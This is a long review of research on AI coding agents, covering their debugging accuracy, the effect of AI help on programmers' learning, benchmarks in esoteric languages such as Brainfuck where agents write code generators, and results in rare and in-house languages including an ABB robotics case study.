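5. **Check the fix.** Both orders are now right, unchanged orders still work, and the old tests pass.

A worse repair would remove the delivery charge from every invoice with at least €50 of goods. That would satisfy the customer who complained, but people who remove a book would still get free delivery. They have no reason to complain, so the engineer would find this second error only by predicting it. A set of instructions for agents in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) requires the agent to predict which inputs will fail and which will pass, and then run them, before it edits anything.

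### Which steps agents do well

Agents can now find the faulty line in a short program almost every time. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in 144 small Python programs. Given only the source code and a description of the problem, agents using Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 picked the right line in 98.2% to 99.9% of cases. When the researchers rewrote the programs to look unfamiliar, the agents still picked the right line in 96.7% to 99.9% of cases.

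The agents also rarely used a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so it can be inspected line by line. When it was optional, they used it in at most 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs and usually ran the code instead. Skill at operating a debugger therefore adds little on problems like these. But the typical program had about 13 lines and a precise specification, and the agents knew from the prompt that it contained one bug, so they did not have to notice that anything was wrong.

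Large systems are harder to debug. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 past bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Each agent received an incident report and the code from before the fix. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, identified 86.1% of the files that contained a cause but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code. Agents often settled early on a plausible explanation and rarely recovered if it was wrong, which Jiang and colleagues call "tunnel vision". GPT-5.5 named an average of 3.6 blocks per diagnosis, and little more than a third of them were right, so an engineer would still have to work out which ones were. The models ran at medium effort and might do better at higher settings.

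Agents repair bugs more successfully when they have a good diagnosis. In a small pilot with six of these bugs, a repair agent edited the right block in 50% of attempts with an accurate diagnosis, 11% with none, and 0% with a poor one. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a larger set of bugs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 78% of one agent's patches solved the problem when it received a diagnosis, compared with 61% when it did not. An engineer who can name the cause should be able to help an agent in the same way, though this is an inference from experiments on agents.

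Agents still don't reproduce bugs reliably. In *WitnessGym* (September 2026), agents had to run code to show that a bug was real. Codex succeeded in 69% of 900 cases and Claude Code in 59%.

Agents can also find the right place in the code and still make the wrong repair. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that three raters examined 153 plausible security patches by Codex and judged that 34 (22%) treated only a symptom. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looks at 12 small repairs that no agent had managed. The leading agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they patched a symptom or misjudged the scope of the repair. In one case, a figure's resolution doubled each time a program reloaded it. The developers had fixed this by changing three lines in the code that saves figures, but an agent changed four files that display them. Because the 12 repairs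 are all ones that no agent had managed, they illustrate how agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

Checking a repair means deciding which of an agent's statements matter. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) analyses 188 failed attempts, which contained about 25 false statements each. Only about one per attempt was decisive, meaning that it led directly to a defect. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 treated a check that protected only changes to a playlist's tracks as if it protected every change to the playlist, so other users could still overwrite a public playlist's details. A second agent assigned to assess the statements caught 17 of 20 decisive errors but also flagged about 26 harmless ones for each. A third of the decisive errors concerned the requirements, where domain expertise helps more than skill at reading code.

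Agents can find bugs that nobody has reported, but not necessarily the ones people care about. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that ten frontier models found in whole repositories with 2,457 that maintainers had fixed, and the two sets differed. Some of the difference may be because the agents found real bugs that the maintainers had missed.

Debugging skill thus seems most useful for questioning the first explanation of a bug and judging the fix, and least useful for finding a faulty line in a small program. But all of these experiments tested agents alone, so they show where a person could help, not how much better a skilled debugger does with an agent than an unskilled one.

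### Learning an unfamiliar library with AI

The most direct evidence on the second claim is a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, January 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks and then, without AI, took a quiz on the concepts involved.

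The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. It may understate the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

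The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown. They suggest that people learn to debug by getting stuck. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for the AI group, and more of their errors involved the ideas behind Trio. The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because it did not vary the number of errors.

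Scores in the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
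| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by size, the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the last three averaged 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were already struggling may have been the ones who kept asking it to fix their code, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations prevents the loss.

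Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the result probably applies to experienced programmers who are learning something new. The study does not show that anyone lost a skill they already had. Participants took the quiz immediately after the task, so we don't know how the two groups would have compared a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because using an agent takes less effort, but they did not test an agent.

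### Understanding one's own program

*(Im)Paired Programming*, a trial from July 2026, did test an agent. It gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half used a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic syntax examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

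The agent group produced more accurate programs in less time. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code without having the full program in front of them:

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part of the code for? | 63% | 86% |
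| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second type, so students with the agent barely recognised their own programs, which is unsurprising because they had not written them. Failing to explain what a part of the code does is a more serious problem for debugging. But the fourth type of question is arguably closest to debugging, and the groups did equally well on it. The researchers suggest these questions may have been too easy, although neither group was close to full marks.

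Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their programs with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the limited chatbot. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance. A statistical model divides this difference into three parts:

better starting code (+17.7) + weaker comprehension (−20.4) + everything else (+6.5) = +3.8

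On this reading, the agent gave students a better program to build on, but they understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers assumed in their model that comprehension affects how well people extend their code. This is reasonable, but they randomised the tool, not the students' comprehension.

Students who put little effort into prompting and reviewing tended to understand less. Those who pasted the task's requirements into a prompt averaged 65% on the questions, compared with 74% for those who translated the requirements into code terms. Students who accepted edits without reviewing them averaged 62%, compared with 78% for those who accepted changes file by file. A student could belong to more than one of these groups. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on a test of web programming beforehand, so their care explains only part of the gap.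 Even they understood their code less well than the average student who had written the code themselves.

These results may not carry over to experienced engineers. The students took part for course credit, and only 16% had expected to extend their programs, so most had little reason to study the code. An engineer who will maintain a program for years has a much stronger reason, and many of the professionals that Huang and colleagues observed reviewed every change. The more knowledgeable students understood their code better with either tool, but the range of knowledge among students is narrow, and the trial included no professional engineers.

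### What developers do after adopting agents

Evidence from real projects is less worrying. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents came into use. Coding effort stayed stable, and all three measures of testing improved slightly. Pull request descriptions became 77% longer, but agents can write these too, so the increase may not reflect more work by developers.

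Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient. Awan also tracked 228 developers in repositories without agents and found the same changes, so a difference-in-differences comparison points to a wider trend rather than complacency.

The improvement in testing may not be general, since *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds no broad change in testing after open-source projects adopted AI. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30% to 37%. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories did not rise, which suggests that reviewers became more lenient towards agents in particular.

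Awan's study is the better guide to whether adopting agents changes reviewing in general, because it had a control group. Yu and colleagues studied the narrower question of how people treat agents' code as they see more of it, and their comparison with human-written code is based on few reviews after June 2025. The agents also improved during the year, so approving more of their work would be reasonable. Neither study measured how many faults reviewers missed.

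They also measured developers' behavior rather than their ability. A developer might write as many tests as before and still have become worse at tracing a fault without help. The results are therefore good evidence that effort has not collapsed, but only weak evidence about skill.

### Juniors who never get the practice

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, when an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, when a novice never becomes good. The two trials are closer to studies of never-skilling, because they measured what people learned during a new task. To show deskilling, researchers would have to test experienced engineers' unaided debugging before and after a long period of using agents.

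Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten engineers with at least five years' experience and ten with at most one. They also gave the juniors 30 minutes to repair a web application using Cursor. The application had three bugs and no error messages, and senior engineers had helped design the task to require intuition. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, in 13 to 26 minutes. Three others fixed two bugs, one fixed a single bug, and one fixed none. The junior who fixed none had mostly asked the agent about concepts, and said afterwards that they should have relied on it more.

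So half of these juniors could do a job that seniors considered difficult for juniors, but few understood the result. Half rated their understanding of the code at 2 out of 5, and nobody chose 5. Their average confidence in coding without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 during the session. However, the juniors had only thirty minutes to get to know the codebase, and Feng and colleagues had no group that worked without AI. The seniors did not attempt the repairs, so the study can't show that they would have done better.

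The interviews suggest that juniors may be missing the second of the five debugging steps, forming a hypothesis, which is also where agents show tunnel vision. One senior said that juniors report that something doesn't work without "offering up a theory" of why. A junior who has never learned to question a hypothesis is poorly equipped to correct an agent that has settled on the wrong one. Another senior, reading the record of a junior's session, described a "prompting spiral" in which the fault remained after the fifth attempt. By contrast, one junior stopped the agent when its edits began to sprawl and found that the fix needed only three lines.

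The seniors disagreed about whether AI will hold juniors back. Several had learned from their own failures, such as taking down a live database. One thought AI would let juniors "create messes faster" and so learn sooner. That works only if the juniors clean up the messes themselves. Some of the juniors were worried too, and one avoided agents because "I might be faster this time but I might not be faster next time."

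Other studies point the same way, but each is weak evidence on its own. Most people interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) thought that learning with AI was shallower. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked seniors about syntax or libraries, only about matters such as project conventions, business rules and architecture. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) looked for signs of AI use in competitive programmers' practice, such as solving problems at the first attempt with few quick retries. Programmers who showed stronger signs improved more slowly, except for members of elite teams. But someone who practises on easy problems would show the same signs even without using AI.

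*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the question remains open because controlled studies can measure learning only on a small scale, and usage data, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show what they learned. For example, the falling share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing code might mean that juniors get less practice, but it doesn't measure their skill.

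Developers can still learn from a repair they delegate to the agent. One junior in the study by Feng and colleagues let the agent fix all three bugs, then asked how the repairs worked and took notes. The two people who did something similar in the Trio trial had the highest quiz scores of any group, but that is too small a sample to show that the habit works.

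## Agents tested on deliberately strange programming languages

The debugging experiments mostly used popular languages such as Python, which models have seen a great deal of in training. To test how models perform when training data is scarce, researchers have used esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. Little public code exists in these languages, and AI companies have no commercial reason to train models on more. In principle, esoteric languages can express any computation that Python can, so a researcher can set the same problem in Python and in an esoteric language and compare the results.

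### One line of Brainfuck

Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. A program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. This line adds two numbers:

`>[-<+>]<`

Suppose that cell 0 holds 4, cell 1 holds 2, and the pointer is at cell 0.

1. `>` moves the pointer to cell 1.
2. `[` starts a loop that runs until cell 1 is zero.
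3. Inside the loop, `-` subtracts 1 from cell 1, `<` moves to cell 0, `+` adds 1 there, and `>` moves back.
4. `]` ends the round. After one round the cells hold 5 and 1, and after two they hold 6 and 0, so the loop stops.
5. `<` returns the pointer to cell 0, which now holds the answer.

The Python equivalent is `a = a + b`.

Reading and printing numbers takes more work. A Brainfuck program reads one character at a time as a numerical code, so "4" arrives as 52 and "2" as 50. Adding them gives 102, which prints as the letter f, so the program has to subtract 48 to print 6. A cell that goes past 255 starts again at 0, so 100 plus 200 gives 44. Cells have no names, so the programmer has to remember what each one holds and where the pointer is. If the programmer leaves out one `<`, every later command acts on the wrong cell.

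### Writing programs without running them

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026, later revised) contains 80 short problems to be solved in five esoteric languages. The easiest include printing a greeting and adding two integers, and the hardest include converting Roman numerals and finding the longest palindrome in a text. A solution counts only if it passes all six hidden tests.

In both Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 9 out of 80, or 11%, and many scores were zero. Every problem solved in the esoteric languages came from the easiest quarter.

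The models had the language's documentation in the prompt, but they were not working as agents, because they could not run anything themselves. Sharma and Chopra tried several kinds of help:

- Three solved examples raised average accuracy by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.
- Eight attempts at each problem instead of one raised GPT-5.4's average across the five languages from 1.5% to 2.5%.
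- Running the program and returning the results, for up to five revisions, helped more. GPT-5.4 went from 2 solved problems to 9 in Befunge-98, its best language.
- Having the model criticise its failed program in words, as a separate reviewer, worked no better than returning the raw results.

Examples can help more when the strange language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested four other languages, including Pyth, a compressed relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

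GPT-5.4's failures differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected only 15% to 20% of its attempts, and the most common failure was wrong output. In the other three languages, at least 70% of attempts failed before they could run. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, but models told to output nothing else still added visible text. The language officially ignores visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter rejected them, which may explain part of the zero score. The added text would often have broken the program anyway, because the spaces between words count as commands.

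Sharma and Chopra concluded on their website for *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) that code generation relies on "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". An earlier version of the paper's abstract suggested that examples and self-reflection exploit models' existing knowledge and do not enable "genuine learning". The revised abstract makes neither claim, and a second experiment soon gave a reason for caution.

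### The same model with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same problems to six coding agents in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026). They left out one language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow. Each agent received the problems in order and could run programs on its own test inputs any number of times. It had three submissions per problem, and the only feedback on each was the number of hidden tests passed. Files it created remained available for later problems.

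GPT-5.4 took part in both experiments, at a setting called xhigh that allows very long reasoning:

| Language | How it works | Public projects on GitHub | Solved in March, best method | Solved as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands and a row of cells | 2,028 | 5 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, read in any direction | 86 | 9 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
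| Unlambda | Functions without variables | 25 | 1 of 80 | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | Programs written as plays | 11 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

The project counts cover only those that developers had labelled with the language's name. Python had 684,596.

Training data was just as scarce for GPT-5.4 in June as in March, so scarcity alone can't explain the March scores. The agents in June also had less information about the hidden tests, so that can't explain the improvement. They saw only how many tests they had passed, while a model revising its program in March saw the tests' inputs and correct outputs. But the agents could experiment, keep files and use other programming languages.

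In March, the website reported that agents were about twice as accurate as models without tools, but Codex solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. In June, GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% in Codex. The model and the rules may both have differed between the two runs, so the improvement can't be attributed to either.

The six agents' results varied enormously, although their scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from popular Python projects, were close together:

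| Agent | SWE-Bench Verified | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
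| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

Random variation does not explain these differences. Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the three runs never differed by more than two problems. Moving the two strongest agents to a different harness also changed their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores by at most two problems. The bottom row is less certain because the settings list the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", the name of a model older than K2.5.

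### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing that code directly. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and they had not suggested it in their main prompts.

A simplified Python helper for adding two Brainfuck cells might look like this:

```
def add(source, target):
    goto(source); emit("[-")
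    goto(target); emit("+")
    goto(source); emit("]")
```

Here `emit` appends text to the Brainfuck program, while `goto` appends the right number of arrows and records the pointer's new position, so Python does the counting instead of the agent. If the pointer starts at cell 0, `add(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, which is the earlier line without its last step, and `add(7, 2)` produces `>>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`.

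Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. According to Sharma and colleagues, it first submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced a program of 24,500 bytes, which passed all six tests. The tests include 100 + 200, whose sum is too big for one cell, and −50 + −25. The generated program stores each number as a sign and separate digits, so the digits of 300 take up three cells.

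Writing 24,500 characters of Brainfuck by hand would be close to hopeless. Suppose that a model gets each character right 99.9% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that any error ruins the program. The chance of a flawless program is then about 15% for the short version, at 1,884 characters (0.999^1884), and about 1 in 40 billion for the long one (0.999^24500). A short, well-tested piece of Python can instead generate the same pattern hundreds of times without error. Opus also reused its code: it generated its 27,631-byte solution to the next problem, multiplication, with the same library.

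The paper's main text describes the failed attempt as hand-written, but a transcript in the appendix shows Opus building a generator before its first submission, which passed two of the six tests. Opus then identifies overflowing cells and negative numbers as the problem and rewrites the generator to handle them. If the transcript is accurate, using a generator was not enough, and Opus also had to work out why the first one failed, as in ordinary debugging.

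Sharma and colleagues tested how much the method mattered by making the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. However, the agents also lost access to the command line, which may explain part of the drop. For example, they couldn't write scripts to test many inputs at once.

The agents needed to write the generator in a language they could already write well, but it didn't have to be Python. GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. Opus solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

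In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 went from 5 solved problems in March to 29 as an agent writing directly and 79 with generators. The rules differed too much for an exact breakdown, but most of the improvement seems to have come from generators. GPT-5.4 had found a way to do most of the work in a familiar language without becoming fluent in Brainfuck. It used fundamentals such as breaking a problem into reusable parts and testing each one.

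The idea may well have come from its training data, since programmers have long written tools that translate other languages into Brainfuck for fun. But an agent that knows the idea still has to build a working tool, and the weaker agents mostly couldn't.

### Advice or working code

The weaker agents might have failed because they didn't think of writing a generator, or because they couldn't build one. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them two kinds of help. One was written advice, based on Opus's work, to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as digits, test many inputs, and fix the generator instead of its output. The other was the same advice plus a small library of working code and some notes, mostly drawn from sessions with Opus. The library contained no solved problems.

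| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 of 80 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 of 80 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 of 80 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 of 80 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 of 80 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 of 80 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck when given the library, but the advice alone made no difference. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini did well once they had the tools, so their obstacle was evidently building them. Haiku couldn't make use of the tools even when it had them. In one failure that Sharma and colleagues describe, an agent follows the advice and writes a generator, but produces faulty Brainfuck with it.

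The Befunge-98 result needs a different explanation, because the only code supplied for that language was a simulator for running programs, whereas the Brainfuck library contained code for building generators. The agents could already run Befunge-98 programs as often as they liked. Perhaps the simulator made faults easier to find because the agents could modify it and call it from their own scripts, though the experiment doesn't show this. It does show that a testing tool can help a great deal even when an agent already has a basic one.

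Sharma and colleagues varied how many times an agent could run a program on each problem. Opus solved more as the limit rose, but Haiku stayed near the bottom even with no limit. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the output that Sonnet used, so its advantage did not come from producing more text.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that written plans helped agents fix bugs in ordinary software, where the agents already knew how to carry out each step, such as writing a test that reproduces the bug. Advice like "store numbers as digits" is less useful to an agent that can't get digit arithmetic to work in Brainfuck. An engineer who directs an agent on an unfamiliar platform may therefore help more by providing a working example or a test tool than by explaining the approach. This is an inference, because no people took part in the experiment with strange languages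 and the helper code came from stronger agents. GPT-5.4 and Opus also built such tools for themselves, so the engineer's help might matter less with the best models.

### Why the scores spread so far

On SWE-Bench Verified, all six agents score within 6.6 percentage points of each other. Opus leads Sonnet by only 0.4 points on that benchmark, but by 65 points in Brainfuck. Someone who looked only at SWE-Bench scores would learn little about which agent could handle unusual work.

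Sharma and colleagues argue that mainstream benchmarks hide such differences, but some hide them more than others. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the best and worst of the same agents are 33 points apart. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the gap is 44 points, but only because Haiku does badly; the other five are within about 3 points. On the esoteric languages, the gap is 88 points.

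When a test becomes too easy, its ranking is a poor guide to which model is more capable. *SvelteBench Visualization* (2026) lists models' results on a popular web framework, and 31 models shared first place with 100% in October. They included GPT-6 Astra and Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%, below the older Opus 4.6.

The wide spread of scores on esoteric languages can overstate the differences between agents. Many of the problems need the same few routines, such as reading and printing large numbers. An agent that gets these right once can reuse the code dozens of times, while one that never does will fail all those problems. Adding the library raised Sonnet's Brainfuck score by 52 problems, or 65 percentage points, though Sonnet may have lacked only a single ability. Its score of 15% therefore doesn't mean that it had less than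 a fifth of Opus's ability to cope with unfamiliar work.

### Scarce data or awkward languages

These languages are hard partly because they are unfamiliar and partly because their inventors made them awkward on purpose. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone would not reduce scores to a few percent, because AI has solved olympiad problems in mathematics. That is not a strong argument, because solving a hard problem in a familiar notation is different from writing thousands of characters without a slip. They also didn't test human programmers, so we don't know how people would do with the same documentation.

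The scores don't follow the amount of public code very closely either. Befunge-98 has fewer public projects than Whitespace, but in March the models solved up to 11% of the problems in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace. Of the four languages in the June experiment, Brainfuck has by far the most public code, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents. A language's awkwardness evidently matters as well as its rarity. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving the role of training data would take a controlled experiment, for example with an invented language and varying amounts of training text.

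The languages are also public, and models have probably seen some Brainfuck. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using a language whose inventor has never published its rules. The model receives an example program, its output and a list of valid symbols, and has 50 messages to learn the language by experiment. Nine of the first 16 models tested solved exactly a sixth of the problems. The easiest of the six levels contains that many problems and requires no knowledge of the language. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had no documentation.

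The agents in the June experiment had a reference card for each language, listing its commands and common mistakes. The problems were short and precise, and an interpreter immediately showed what a program did. A company's own configuration language, by contrast, may have an outdated manual and no safe way to test a change. New practical languages such as Gleam are far less awkward than Brainfuck, but a useful program in one may depend on many libraries, each with its own rules.

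Immediate feedback also can't supply a missing requirement, such as whether gift wrapping counts towards the online shop's minimum spend for free delivery. The experiments show that strong agents can master strange rules that are written down, which is different from discovering unwritten ones.

The published scores cover models released up to early 2026. The June test is of little use for measuring newer ones, because GPT-5.4 failed only one of the 320 problems, which leaves a better model almost no room to improve. Sharma and Chopra scheduled a new round for 1 November 2026, with at least 40 unpublished problems and possibly another language. An unpublished language would be harder for agents than new problems in the current languages, since agents that have already built a Brainfuck generator can reuse the method on new Brainfuck problems.

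## New languages, specialised code and new problems

Many companies need code in languages that are rare in models' training data, such as those invented in-house or supported only by a machine's manufacturer. New general-purpose languages also appear every few years. These languages have more practical use than esoteric ones such as Brainfuck. They are also much less awkward to program in, so they give a better idea of how much scarce training data matters by itself.

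### Languages with little public code

*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, June 2026) tested models in nine languages. Two were new. Gleam reached its first stable version in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler came out that December. In July 2025 GitHub had about 2,900 public projects in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python. R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket were in between, with 22,000 to 981,000 projects each. Earlier research had treated these five as languages that models handle badly.

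The researchers used the same 736 problems in every language. Each problem consisted of a description and the first line of a function, and each model had one attempt to write the rest. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3, all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025.

| Languages | Average over three problem sets | Average on the hardest set |
|---|---|---|
| Python and Java | 79% | 74% |
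| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket | 62% | 52% |
| Gleam and MoonBit | 9% | 0.7% |

The middle group has 60 results (five languages, three problem sets and four models), and 49 of them were above 50%. Ten of the 11 lower results came from the two Qwen models, and nine were on the hardest set. So the older claim that models can't program in rare languages no longer holds in general, even for models that are now old. Performance also depends on more than the amount of public code. Lua has about half as many projects as R, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python helps.

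In the two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures were syntax errors, meaning that the code broke the language's grammar and could not run. For o3-mini in Gleam, the share was up to 90%. In most of the other languages, it was below 10%. The few successes in the new languages were mostly on trivial problems. For example, a function for the volume of a cube needs only the line `return l * l * l`, which is the same in MoonBit as in Java.

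In a familiar language, the typical failure is a program that runs but is wrong. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, gave two models 315 contest problems to solve in Python. Wrong answers made up 92% of GPT-4o's failures and 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The compiler reports syntax errors, but a wrong answer goes unnoticed unless somebody has a test for it.

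### Teaching a model a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues tried several ways to improve the scores. The simplest was to put five similar functions in the prompt. This raised o3-mini's score on the hardest MoonBit problems from 1% to 12%, but GPT-4o's score in Gleam rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. Adding relevant passages from the documentation usually helped a little less than the examples did.

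Further training worked better. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder on the hardest set:

| Remedy | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Training on single functions with descriptions | 3% | 11% |
| Training on whole files and documentation | 12% | 26% |
| The same, plus instruction transfer | 26% | 33% |

The third row started from a base model, which continues text but has not learned to follow instructions. Instruction transfer adds that ability back by arithmetic on the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

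new weight = weight after training on the language + (instruction model's weight − base model's weight)

For example, if one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after training on Gleam and 0.48 in the published version that follows instructions, the new weight is 0.53 + (0.48 − 0.50) = 0.51. Repeating this for every weight needs no further training, so it takes very little computation.

A company could do the same for a private language if it has enough code. The MoonBit training set contained 13.1 million tokens of code, or roughly 1.3 million lines at ten tokens a line. Many companies will have less than that in a language of their own.

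These scores are weak evidence of what an agent can do in Gleam today. The models could not run their code, so they never saw the compiler's messages about their syntax errors. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in even rarer languages once it could run programs. Newer models have also had more Gleam code to learn from.

### Two days with robotics engineers

A robot's program is harder to check, because the arm can hit something even when the syntax is correct. For the case study *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (October 2026), Fares and Herbold observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, which automates production lines. The engineers program ABB robots in RAPID, ABB's own language, and check the result by watching a simulated robot move. They had used the simulator for 7 to 14 years.

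Each engineer worked on six tasks in one day, three with an agent and three without. Eight weeks later, all but one engineer, who couldn't attend, did six similar tasks with the conditions swapped. The agent was Claude Code. Customers' data had to stay in the building, so the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025, running on a local server. It could read and edit the code but had no access to the simulator.

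The table shows how many attempts the engineers finished within the time limit over both days:

| Task | Limit | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a program with near-copies of existing code | 60 min | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Write documentation | 30 min | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Find and fix eight planted errors | 30 min | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Reverse a sequence of movements | 30 min | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
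| Write routes between all pairs of positions | 45 min | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Stack batteries | 45 min | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | | 4 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The team lead rated how well each solution worked on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meets the company's expectations. Solutions made with the agent averaged 1.7 on the first day and 1.8 on the second, compared with about 2.3 without AI on both days. The team lead knew which solutions involved the agent, which may have influenced the ratings. The agent also did badly on the debugging task, which did not depend on these ratings. On the second day, both engineers without AI fixed all eight errors, while the engineer with the agent fixed the two syntax errors but none of the six logic errors.

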